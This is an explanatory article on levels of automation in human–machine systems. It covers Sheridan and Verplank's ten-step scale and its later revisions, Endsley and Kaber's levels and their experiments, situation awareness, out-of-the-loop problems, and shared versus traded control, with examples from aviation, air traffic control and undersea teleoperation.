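# Levels of automation: Sheridan's ten-step scale, Endsley's shifting levels, and continuous alternatives

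## What is a level of automation, and why does it matter to the person in charge?

Automation means that a machine, usually a computer, does something that a person used to do. That is roughly Parasuraman and Riley's definition, which *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) quotes alongside one from Lee and See. Lee and See define automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information ...". Their definition is useful because it names different kinds of work, any of which a designer can give to a machine while leaving the rest with a person.

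A level of automation is a named step on a scale that sets out who decides, who acts and whom the machine must inform. At a low level, a computer that helps run a refinery shows the operator (the person who works with or supervises the machine) some possible valve settings and waits for a choice. At a higher level, it picks a setting and asks for approval. At a still higher level, it changes the valve and reports afterwards. The best-known scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, has ten steps.

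The level of automation matters to operators because it determines what they do during the hours when the machine is working. People gain much of their understanding of a process, and most of their skill in running it, by doing the work themselves. When the machine fails, operators have to take over with whatever understanding and skill they still have.

### Sorting tasks between people and machines

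Designers long asked, for each task, whether a person or a machine should do it. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) gave the classic answer. Its ten psychologists, working for the American board that was planning future air traffic control, judged people better at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding fast, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once. They also cautioned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, and some of the advantages they credited to people have since weakened.

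Read literally, the lists assign each task entirely to whichever performs it better, the person or the machine. Fitts and his colleagues were less rigid than many who later cited them. They also sketched four possible control systems with different degrees of human involvement: fully automatic control; automatic control with a person monitoring; semi-automatic control in which people perform certain critical functions; and control by people with better displays and computers to help them. They objected to the monitoring arrangement because people with long stretches of nothing to do grow bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, and because a controller cannot decide sensibly in an emergency without having followed the traffic for some time before it. They preferred to have machines check people, and pointed to the railways, which had long relied mainly on automatic equipment to prevent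 collisions.

Sorting tasks by who does them best leaves out how the sorting affects the person. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) agreed with earlier writers that the method ignores how person and computer fit together and how the operator is to stay skilled and motivated. In practice, according to Kaber and Endsley (1997) in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, designers tended to consider only what the computer could do, automated as much of that as possible, and left the operator a fragmented set of tasks that is hard to train anyone for.

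*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) says that researchers had traditionally treated allocation as binary, with each task given to either a person or a machine, and had more recently begun discussing intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep the operator involved. But sharing a task with a computer can add to the operator's work. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which computer aid made the whole system perform worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

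### From doing to supervising

Under supervisory control, a person instructs and monitors a computer that runs a process, and sometimes intervenes. A refinery operator, for example, sets a target temperature, and the computer moves the valves. If something goes wrong, the operator takes direct control, steadies the process and then returns control to the computer.

Kaber and Endsley distinguish the supervisor's job from two others that are easily confused with it. A monitor only watches for a critical event, such as a needle passing a certain mark, whereas a supervisor may also choose plans, direct the system to a new goal and decide from moment to moment what to do by hand. A passive information processor follows the decisions of another controller, human or machine, and accepts or rejects them. The distinctions are subtle, and one operator may fill all three roles within an hour, but in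 each role another person or a machine closes the valves.

### What the operator knows, and how researchers measure it

Situation awareness is Mica Endsley's term for perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. A person can do the first two correctly and still get the third wrong. Suppose our refinery operator notices the pressure rising in a vessel and correctly attributes it to a sticking outlet valve. She expects the automatic controller to level the pressure off within a few minutes, but the controller has already done all it can and the pressure will keep climbing. Because she doesn't foresee this, she sees no need to act.

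People usually cite accident reviews to argue that the level of automation matters. Endsley reported in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, that problems of situation awareness were a major causal factor in 88% of the human-error accidents in a review of major airlines from 1989 to 1992. The figure needs careful reading because reviewers classify accidents already knowing how they ended, and with hindsight there is nearly always something the crew failed to grasp.

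A more direct measure is SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment and asks the operator where things are, what they mean and what will happen next. The experimenter then scores the answers against the simulator's record. The method requires a simulator that can be paused, and pausing it interrupts the work under study.

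Self-ratings, such as the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), are easier to collect, but operators do not know what they have missed, so a confident and badly mistaken operator can rate his own awareness highly. Some researchers instead treat errors and slow responses as indirect signs of poor awareness, but an operator can know exactly what is wrong and still fumble the repair, or know little and succeed by luck. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance, which is a good reason not to infer one from the other.

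In *Situation awareness measurement*, Salmon and colleagues reviewed the existing techniques for use in military command systems and concluded that none was yet valid and reliable for that setting. The more recent *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, counted 38 tools and found limited evidence that most of them were sound. SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity, but it also drew complaints that it is awkward to use.

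Researchers usually measure mental workload alongside awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe workload as the allocation of a person's limited internal resources to meet external demands. The standard instrument is the Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. Operators rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and the overall score is a weighted average of the six ratings. This is also a self-report, but the feeling of strain is a large part of what researchers want to measure.

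Automation often does not lower the workload score, even though relief from work is much of its purpose. Endsley's talk lists studies in which pilots reported the same or higher workload in the critical phases of flight, and in which people who only monitored found monitoring demanding.

### Out of the loop

The "loop" is the control cycle of reading the state of the process, deciding, acting, and seeing what the action did. An operator is out of the loop when they no longer follow the process well enough to take over promptly. Researchers have proposed several causes, and it helps to consider them separately because a remedy for one may not help with another.

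Vigilance has been studied the longest. Bainbridge, drawing on experiments by Mackworth, writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concludes that an automatic alarm should watch for rare faults, and then asks who will notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. However, the half-hour limit applies to displays on which almost nothing changes, and a supervisor with several active tasks is not watching that kind of display.

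Complacent operators trust the automation, so they see no reason to check it even though they could. Kaber and Endsley associate complacency with highly reliable automation and give the example of the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 at Detroit. The crew tried to take off with the flaps and slats wrongly set. They relied on a warning system to catch that mistake, but it failed, and only one person on board survived.

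An operator can also be attentive and suitably suspicious but still know too little, because people learn less about a process by watching decisions than by making them. Bainbridge says a working operator keeps in mind a set of predictions and decisions about the process, which takes time to build up. People who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over from a computer in a hurry doesn't have time to do this.

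Automation may also deprive operators of feedback, by removing cues they used to rely on or by correcting for a fault and so hiding it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine, so the pilot didn't notice the problem until the autopilot itself gave out. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge had warned of this kind of camouflage and wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

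Loss of skill, the last of the proposed causes, develops over months and years. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with few actions and a smooth change in output, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may control the plant like a novice when he takes over. He may not be able to tell whether the fault or his own actions are causing the swings on the display.

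Real accidents rarely have a single, isolated cause. Endsley's main case is the Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Its highly experienced crew meant to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo and entered "R" in the flight computer. The computer's database assigned that letter to a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice and several more minutes to work out what the automation had done. They turned back towards their course, still descending. They knew their altitude, but nothing indicates that they knew how close the ground was.

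Trust, weak feedback and passive processing all contributed to that, but we can't determine from this case how much each one mattered. We need experiments to learn how often automation puts people out of the loop, because even if we collected many such cases, nobody compiles a matching list of flights on which automation quietly prevented a crash.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argues that these problems are connected. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to eliminate them, but still leaves them the tasks the designer "cannot think how to automate". These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and they include the hardest one, taking over when something has gone wrong. She observes that the operator then needs to have more skill and a lighter workload than average, but automation has made both unlikely. The operator is also asked to check that the computer is doing the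 job well, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator.

The most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a later version of this idea, called the "automation conundrum", in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively as the automation becomes more reliable and robust.

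Bainbridge based her short argument on other people's studies and on industrial experience, mostly in process plants, and she labels some of her claims as conjectures. She wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost, where a failure runs its course in seconds, as in some nuclear reactors. For slower processes she suggested a period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. Three decades later, Baxter and colleagues revisited her list in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

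### Three things that can be discrete or continuous

If the person in charge is too little involved, an intermediate level of automation and a continuous blend of human and machine control both seem like natural solutions. People who compare the two often misunderstand each other because "discrete" and "continuous" can apply to three different things.

| What is in question | Discrete | Continuous |
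|---|---|---|
| The scale that describes a system | Named or numbered steps | A position on a line |
| The division of control at one moment | Each part of the task belongs wholly to one party | Both act on the same task at once, each with a share |
| The way that division changes over time | A switch | A gradual fade |

The scale only describes the automation. Grading the same autopilot on ten steps or on a line from 0 to 100 does not change the pilot's work.

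The division of control is a property of the machine. In traded control, the person and the machine take turns doing the whole task. In shared control, they act on it together, and an authority weight between 0 and 1 gives the machine's share of the blended command. For example, if a driver holds the steering wheel straight while a lane-keeping system commands ten degrees to the left, an authority weight of 0.3 produces a blended command of three degrees to the left.

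Whether the division of control changes over time is a separate choice. Endsley treats how much to automate and when to automate as different design questions. Levels address how much, and adaptive automation, in which the level or the allocation of tasks changes during work, addresses when. In the narrow sense of "adaptive", the machine makes the change; if the operator makes it, the automation is usually called "adaptable". The lane-keeping system above could hold its weight at 0.3 for the whole journey, giving a continuous division that never changes. An autopilot that the pilot switches on and off has an all-or-nothing division that changes abruptly. A third system might raise its weight from 0 to 1 over five seconds, so that control is blended during the handover but all-or-nothing before and after it.

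Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others. If a gradual handover beats an abrupt one in an experiment, that supports changing how control passes between person and machine, but not giving up a ten-step scale. Likewise, a finer scale would not have helped the crew at Cali work out where the ground was.

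## What does Sheridan's ten-step scale say?

### Working at the bottom of the sea

The ten-step scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of research on controlling underwater machines from a distance. A teleoperator is a vehicle or arm with its own sensors and motors that a person operates remotely, for example to search the seabed or recover a lost object. Sheridan and Verplank wrote the 188-page report at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under a US Navy contract, and the levels of automation appear in a three-page table.

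Teleoperators were attractive because divers were reaching the limits of how deep they could work, and an alarming number were dying in the North Sea. But an operator steering an arm from a ship had to see through a camera, often in cloudy water. The signals could arrive late and noisy, and the arm might not face the same way as the operator. It was also slower and clumsier than a human hand. Fixed automation could repeat the same movements, but many undersea jobs were different every time. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, quote Sheridan and Verplank as saying that nobody had, or understood how to build, a robot that could work out the job for itself.

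But computers were getting smaller and cheaper, and a computer could run the arm on its own for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person watched and occasionally stepped in. This was supervisory control in its original setting. T. L. Brooks, who was writing a thesis in the same laboratory, was developing a system called SUPERMAN that worked this way. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guides the gripper onto the nut once and presses a button to record the position. The operator then uses other buttons to add commands to grip with a certain force, turn through half a circle and pull. If the arm meets more than a set resistance when it pulls, the nut is still on the thread, so the computer moves the arm back, opens the gripper and starts again. Otherwise, the nut has come free and the computer returns control to the operator.

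The operator could interrupt this program at any moment by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button, but taking over manual control was harder. In one of the manual modes, the remote arm copied the position of a "master" arm that the operator moved by hand. The two arms ended up in different positions while the computer was running the remote arm, so the system needed a special takeover state to deal with the mismatch before manual control could resume.

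Sheridan and Verplank predicted that better computers might replace some human functions but would place greater demands on others (quoted in Johnson and colleagues). Bainbridge made a similar argument five years later.

### Sharing control and trading it

The MIT group already distinguished shared control from traded control, and taking the nut off the bolt is an example of traded control. The group also named the computer's roles in each. In shared control, the computer may extend the operator's performance beyond what the operator could manage alone, or relieve the operator by making the same work easier. In traded control, the computer may back the operator up, ready to take over if the operator fails, or replace the operator altogether.

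In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) gives more familiar examples. Power steering extends a driver's strength. A lane-keeping system that nudges the steering wheel relieves the driver of some of the work. A person can also extend the automation. In some aircraft, pilots can add their own force to the controls when they think the autopilot is not manoeuvring well enough. For trading, Inagaki describes pilots who usually steer and manage altitude themselves at take-off, often hand both jobs to the automation in cruise, and may take one back for the descent.

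Inagaki also counts "partitioning" as a kind of sharing, as when a driver steers while the computer holds the speed. The two are sharing the work if we treat driving as one task, but if we treat steering and holding speed as separate tasks, each does one of them alone.

The ten levels describe trading control much better than sharing it. They specify who selects an action, who approves it and who starts it, as if these steps happened one after another. A driver's arms and a power-steering motor turn the wheel together, and no level on the scale describes that. Johnson and colleagues argue that levels lead designers to treat activity as sequential when it is often simultaneous. A designer who wants to blend a person's commands with a machine's therefore needs another way to describe how they share control.

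### Two versions of the ten levels

Most people who cite the 1978 report do not use its wording. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the familiar list in 2000. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) reprints it, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) uses it to summarize Sheridan and Verplank's levels. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) gives the older levels in a form closer to the original. The table paraphrases both versions.

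| Level | 1978 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | The computer helps to work out the options | The computer presents all the options |
| 3 | The computer helps to work out the options and recommends one, which the person can ignore | The computer cuts the options to a few |
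| 4 | The computer picks an action, and the person may or may not carry it out | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer picks an action and tells the person early enough to stop it | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead |
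| 7 | The computer does the whole job and reports what it did | The computer acts, then has to report |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | The computer acts and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides what to tell the person | The computer acts and reports only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all and, if it does, whether to tell the person | The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person |

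The wording had mostly changed well before 2000, since Inagaki reproduces nearly the same list from a 1992 work by Sheridan. Some of the changes affect the meaning. Level 1 became purely manual work, whereas in 1978 the person still handed the job to a computer to carry out, which makes sense for an arm on the seabed that nobody can reach by hand.

At the old level 3, the person had the options as well as a recommendation. The later level 3 gives a shortened list, so the person may never see what the computer rejected. The old levels 3 and 4 were also very similar, because at both the computer singled out one action and the person was free to do something else.

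Level 6 changed in a way that matters for oversight. In the 1978 version, the computer had to inform the person "in plenty of time" to stop the action. In the later version, the person has only a restricted time to veto it, so level 6 now covers a computer that gives three seconds' warning, which the 1978 wording excluded.

The later list also dropped the 1978 distinction between levels 9 and 10. In the 1978 version, the computer at level 9 did a job and chose what to report, and only at level 10 did it also judge whether the job needed doing. In the later list, level 10 differs from level 9 mainly in that the computer never has to consider the person.

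The scope of the scale also changed. Johnson and colleagues point out that the 1978 table covered decision making for "a single elemental decisive step", such as whether to close the gripper now. Level 10 meant the computer had full control of that step. The same undersea arm could be at level 10 for closing its gripper and at level 1 for choosing which object to pick up. In 2000, Parasuraman and colleagues applied the list to the selection of decisions and actions, one of the four stages of work they distinguished. Other researchers have used the levels to grade whole systems, which Johnson and colleagues think goes far beyond the scale's purpose.

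Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected, and he did not always use ten. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), an article for air traffic controllers, lists nine steps, leaving out the one at which the computer decides whether to report. Some sources, such as PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, use an eight-step revision that replaces everything above level 7 with a single fully autonomous step.

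### Two aircraft on converging paths

Suppose two airliners are flying at 35,000 feet, one north and one east, on paths that will cross in six minutes. One air traffic controller is responsible for both. Her computer can find altitude changes that would keep them apart and, at the higher levels of automation, can order a crew to make one. The table follows the scale's 2000 wording. The action in this example is sending the order, and we assume the pilots comply.

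| Level | Who finds the options? | Who chooses? | Who sends the order? | Can the controller stop it? | What does the computer tell her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controller | Controller | Controller | It is her own order | Nothing |
| 2 | Computer | Controller | Controller | It is her own order | All the workable changes of altitude |
| 3 | Computer | Controller | Controller | It is her own order | The best two or three |
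| 4 | Computer | Controller, who can take or leave one proposal | Controller | It is her own order | One proposal |
| 5 | Computer | Computer, subject to her approval | Computer | Yes, by withholding approval | The proposal, beforehand |
| 6 | Computer | Computer, subject to her veto | Computer | Yes, until the time runs out | The proposal and the deadline, beforehand |
| 7 | Computer | Computer | Computer | No | What it ordered, always, but afterwards |
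| 8 | Computer | Computer | Computer | No | What it ordered, if she asks |
| 9 | Computer | Computer | Computer | No | What it ordered, if it decides to tell her |
| 10 | Computer | Computer | Computer | No | Nothing |

The first four levels differ in how many options the computer shows the controller. If either aircraft can climb or descend by 1,000 or 2,000 feet, there are eight options. At level 2 the controller sees all eight. At level 3 she might see two of them, and at level 4 only one, such as bringing the northbound aircraft down to 34,000 feet. At all four levels she decides and sends the order herself.

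The controller chooses freely here, but the computer can still have a great deal of influence because it has already narrowed the list. Johnson and colleagues ask who really holds the power when one party filters the options and the other has no independent way of knowing what they were. A pilot may have just told the controller about severe turbulence at 34,000 feet, and the computer does not have this information. If both options on her short list would send an aircraft to that altitude, she has to realise that better ones are missing and work them out herself, as she would at level 1.

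The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) on aircraft operates close to level 4. When two aircraft are about to collide, it issues an instruction to climb or descend. Inagaki puts it at level 4 because pilots may disregard the instruction if they are certain it is wrong, and because the system cannot move the aircraft itself. However, pilots are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. Level 4 accurately describes their formal freedom, but it would apply equally to a suggestion they had ten minutes to consider.

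### From approval to veto

At levels 5 and 6, the controller learns about the order before it goes out and can prevent it, but the levels differ in what happens if she does nothing. At level 5 the order waits for her approval, so if she is busy with another pair of aircraft, nobody moves the northbound airliner and the two airliners keep converging. At level 6 the order goes out when the time limit expires, whether she agreed with it, failed to notice it or was still trying to understand it.

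For this reason Inagaki draws the line for human authority between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5 the person keeps the final say, and from level 6 the system may violate the principle that people should always have it. That seems right where the time limit is short. With a long limit and an attentive operator, a veto can give almost as much control as approval does. The level number indicates that there is a time limit but not how long it is. In his 2014 article Sheridan asks whether an air traffic controller who gets an alert would have time to drop an unrelated task, understand the situation, decide and contact the aircraft. He notes that decision aids between levels 2 and 5 were then beginning to appear at controllers' workstations.

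Designers still have reasons to go past level 5. Inagaki describes an automatic system that keeps combat aircraft from hitting the ground. It first warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot responds aggressively enough, the system does nothing more. If the pilot does not respond, it takes control and flies the escape manoeuvre. Inagaki places this system at level 6. A system that waited for approval could not help a pilot who had lost consciousness.

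The choice of level can add time and effort even when the operator is alert. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated an emergency procedure for a ruptured tube in the steam generator of a nuclear plant, and compared levels 5, 6 and 7 for shutting off the coolant in one pipe. Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, and level 7 gave the best results for mental workload. These results come from a computer model that estimated workload from moment to moment, not from measurements of how real operators felt or performed, but they show that the best level can depend on what the designer is trying to improve.

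The 1978 table breaks each level into functions for the person and the computer, which Johnson and colleagues list as requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling. Level 6 relies on the person being able to stop the computer, but they found no function for stopping, so someone who built a system from that list could leave out the stop button.

### After the veto

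The controller loses her veto at level 7. From level 7 to level 10, the computer finds the options, chooses one and sends the order without waiting for anybody, and the levels differ only in what she is told about it. Moving a system from level 9 down to level 7 would keep her better informed but would not let her prevent the order.

The information still matters for what she does next. At level 7 she learns that the northbound aircraft is descending and can keep other traffic out of its way. At level 8 she has to ask, and she may have no reason to ask unless she already suspects a change. At level 10 she might see the altitude change on her radar display and have to guess why. If she dislikes the order, she can perhaps reverse it with another. That works for many altitude changes but would not work for a missile launch, and the scale does not distinguish reversible actions from irreversible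 ones.

Moving up one level changes different things at different points on the scale. Going from 3 to 4 shortens a list. Going from 5 to 6 reverses the effect of the operator's silence, and going from 8 to 9 changes only who decides whether she gets a report. Nothing suggests that these steps are equal in size, and it is not obvious that they all belong on the same dimension. Johnson and colleagues say the scale mixes task work, such as selecting an action, with a simple kind of teamwork, such as approving or telling. They also doubt that the levels are in a true order, because whether starting an action matters more than telling someone about it depends on the action and the information.

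The bundling also leaves out some sensible designs. For example, a computer could ask for the controller's approval, send the order and then report whether the crew had received it, combining the consent of level 5 with the report of level 7. Sheridan and Verplank seem to have realised that such combinations were possible. According to Johnson and colleagues, a footnote to the original table mentioned other variations, but the condensed lists omit this footnote.

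### Who may change the level

The scale describes who does what in a single decision. It doesn't cover whether that arrangement will change later or who is allowed to change it. In *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, Sheridan (2011) set out to sharpen the distinctions between the five terms in the title.

The air traffic example shows how these terms differ. If the computer needs the controller's approval for each order, its level of automation is 5. If it moves to level 7 by itself whenever traffic becomes heavy, the system also has adaptive automation. Allocation authority is the right to decide on such a move, and it could belong to the computer, the controller or her supervisor. The controller's job is supervisory control at either level. Adaptive control is an older engineering term for a control system that adjusts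 its own settings as the process changes, as an autopilot might when the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter. The autopilot can do that without changing how it and the pilot divide the work.

In his 2014 article, Sheridan judged that nearly all aviation automation was adaptable, meaning the pilot or controller was responsible for setting the mode, rather than adaptive, meaning the computer changed it. Two difficulties with adaptive automation are giving the computer a fast and reliable way to measure how busy the operator is and deciding how long it should wait before taking control.

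Aegis, a naval combat system that Inagaki discusses, shows why a designer has to decide both the level of automation and who can change it. In manual mode, the operator controls everything. In a second mode, the weapon process is automatic, but the operator has to press the fire button. In the third, the ship defends itself without the operator, who may not have time to act. We can assign each mode a level, but we still need to know who can select the third one.

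Inagaki also applies the scale to the decision to switch. If the computer starts the automation in an emergency without asking, he rates the switch at level 7 or higher, and if the computer prepares everything but needs the operator's approval, he rates it at level 5. One system can therefore have two ratings. Our controller's computer might be at level 5 for orders to aircraft and at level 7 for changing its own mode. She would have to approve every order until the computer switched modes, and the computer would tell her about the switch afterwards.

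## How did Endsley divide automation into levels, and what did her experiments find?

Mica Endsley came to levels of automation through fighter aircraft. Before becoming an academic, she led a research programme at the aircraft manufacturer Northrop on situation awareness, workload and expert systems for the next generation of fighter cockpits, according to a biographical note in Kaber's *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation* (2000). An expert system is a computer program that applies rules, usually drawn from human specialists, to recommend or make a decision. Sheridan and Verplank had considered how to help an operator move a mechanical arm, whereas an expert system in a cockpit helps with judgement, for example by working out which of several approaching aircraft is the greatest threat.

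In 1987 Endsley proposed a scale for dividing decisions between a pilot and such a system. It has five levels, including one where the pilot works without help. The table follows Gawron's summary of who decides and who acts at each level, and the last column gives the nearest steps on Sheridan's scale, as worded in 2000.

| Endsley's level | Who decides? | Who acts? | Nearest Sheridan level |
|---|---|---|---|
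| No automation | Person | Person | 1 |
| Decision support | Person, after a suggestion from the system | Person | 2 to 4 |
| Consensual artificial intelligence | System, if the person agrees | System | 5 |
| Monitored artificial intelligence | System, unless the person vetoes it | System | 6 |
| Full automation | System | System | 7 to 10 |

Endsley kept Sheridan's distinction between a computer that needs human approval to act and one that acts unless a human vetoes it. She merged his levels 7 to 10 into a single level, dropping his distinctions between computers that always report what they have done, report on request or stay silent.

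### An expert system that fails

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested these five levels in an experiment published in 1995. Participants worked on a car-navigation task with an expert system, which did as much of the deciding as their level allowed. The expert system then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves. Endsley and Kiris used SAGAT questions to find out what participants knew, and they timed the decisions after the failure.

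People who had worked with the automation could report the basic facts of the situation (what Endsley calls perception) about as well as people who had worked manually, but they did worse on questions about what those facts meant for the task (comprehension). Gawron reproduces a chart in which the percentage of correct responses is highest under manual control, lowest under full automation, and in between at the three intermediate levels. Low awareness was also associated with slow decisions after the expert system failed.

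Endsley and Kiris thought the participants most likely understood less because they had shifted from active to passive processing and were following somebody else's decisions. The pattern of answers supports this. A person whose attention has lapsed, or who trusts the system too much to look at the display, should miss the facts as well as their meaning. These participants had evidently looked at the display, but they had not needed to do anything with what they saw. Someone watching a computer choose between two roads can see the traffic on one of them without considering whether it matters, which they would have to do if they were choosing themselves.

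The decision times are harder to interpret than the answers, because participants who had been choosing routes all along had more recent practice. The others may have been slower partly because they were out of practice, but that doesn't explain as well why they understood less of the situation.

Gawron describes a later study by Casner and colleagues in which sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator at different levels of automation. The researchers concluded that pilots who used automation had kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, but not their cognitive skills. Endsley and Kiris similarly found that people could still see the information but lost some of their ability to think it through. However, they measured understanding within one session, while Casner's result concerns skills that fade over a career.

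Passive processing is unlikely to be the whole explanation on a long flight, where pilots' minds may also wander. In another simulator study that Gawron summarises, 18 airline pilots reported that 21% of their thoughts were unrelated to the task when the flight went to plan, compared with 7% when it did not. People have less opportunity for their minds to wander in a laboratory session than on an overnight transatlantic flight.

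### The original case for intermediate levels

Full automation can leave people with too little understanding, and manual work can leave them with too much to do. In 1997, Kaber and Endsley argued for levels in between, where people and computers share responsibility for a process. They expected three benefits. People would stay involved enough to remain alert and know the state of the system. They would also catch some of the computer's bad decisions. And the computer's data processing would still improve performance.

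Their method starts with a list of the functions the work requires, such as monitoring a plant. The designer breaks each function into tasks, such as scanning a display or converting a reading into a more useful form, and then matches the tasks to what people and computers can sense and process. The method is close to Fitts's lists, with the important addition that the designer has to consider how each arrangement will work during a failure as well as on a normal day. An arrangement that wastes a little of the computer's speed may be worth having if it leaves the operator able to take over.

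In her talk *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley said that people perform well when they are involved in the task and aware of the situation "but not overloaded". She complained that designers had concentrated on overload and ignored involvement and awareness.

### Ten levels and four functions

The 1987 scale covers decisions that an expert system can help with, but not machines such as power tools and conveyor belts, which help people carry out decisions. Endsley and David Kaber therefore developed a broader scale, which they published in full in 1999. They wanted it to fit piloting, air traffic control, advanced manufacturing and the remote control of robots, all of which involve several competing goals, many tasks at once and too little time.

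They divided the work into four functions. Monitoring means scanning displays to find out the system's state. Generating means coming up with options or strategies, selecting means deciding on one, and implementing means carrying it out. Each level assigns each function to the person, the computer or both.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
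| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
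| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

If the air traffic controller has two aircraft on converging paths, at level 3 she works out and chooses a change of altitude, and the computer sends the order. At level 5 the computer also proposes some changes, which she can consider alongside her own. At level 7 she has to pick from the computer's list. At level 8 she can still contribute ideas, but the computer chooses. At level 9 the computer does everything while she monitors it, and at level 10 she no longer monitors it.

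Sheridan's scale mostly follows one decision from the first options to the final report. Endsley and Kaber's scale has no column for whether the person approves the computer's actions or whether the computer reports them. A computer that always reports its actions and one that never does could both be at level 9 of their scale, although the controller would find them very different to work with. Unlike Sheridan's, though, their scale separates help with thinking of options from help with carrying them out, and it allows a person and a computer to perform the same function together.

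Endsley and Kaber chose ten of the 81 possible ways to assign each of four functions to the human, the computer, or both. Monitoring hardly varies among these levels, since the human and computer share it at every level from 2 to 9. We can therefore learn a good deal about the other three functions from an experiment with these levels, but very little about who should do the monitoring.

A higher level means more automation overall in Endsley and Kaber's judgement, but the computer can do less of a particular task than it did at the level below. From level 3 to level 4, the computer starts helping with options, but the person takes back part of the implementation. From level 6 to level 7, the person takes back all of the selection.

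### What "shared control" means here

Three of the level names can mislead readers who know the same words from engineering. At Endsley and Kaber's level 4, "shared control", the person and the computer both suggest options, the person chooses one, and they divide the work of carrying it out. They may do that work simultaneously or in turns, whereas engineers use "shared control" to mean simultaneous control.

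When Kaber applied the scale to an airliner, level 4, called "shared control", meant that the pilot switched between setting the flight path through a programmable control unit and through a panel of direct settings for speed, heading and altitude. An engineer would probably call this traded control. Results for level 4 therefore provide no evidence about systems that blend human and machine commands with an authority weight.

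"Blended decision making" does not involve such a weight either, because it means joint responsibility for choosing an option. "Supervisory control" has a narrower meaning at Endsley's level 9 than in Sheridan's work, where the nut-and-bolt operator was a supervisor even though he wrote the whole plan himself.

### Thirty students and a screen full of boxes

Endsley and Kaber tested all ten levels with a computer game based on an earlier one by Tulga and Sheridan. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved at different speeds towards a deadline at the centre of the screen, and the player had to select and eliminate them before they reached it. Eliminating a box earned a reward, letting one expire brought a penalty, and a half-finished elimination earned nothing. Nobody could eliminate every box, so players needed a strategy for limiting the penalties.

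Thirty university students played four ten-minute trials. In two trials, the automation failed at three random moments, and the student had to play manually for one minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the game at three random moments to ask SAGAT questions.

Because the failures and the freezes happened in separate trials, the questions could not disturb a student's recovery. But the experimenters could not see whether the students who understood the game best at the moment of failure recovered fastest. The experiment was also small. Thirty students did four trials each, 120 in total, so if the experimenters spread them evenly, each level had six trials with failures and six with freezes.

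While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where the computer helped with implementation but the student did all the planning. At level 3 they could line up several boxes and let the computer work through them. Both levels were considerably better than manual control.

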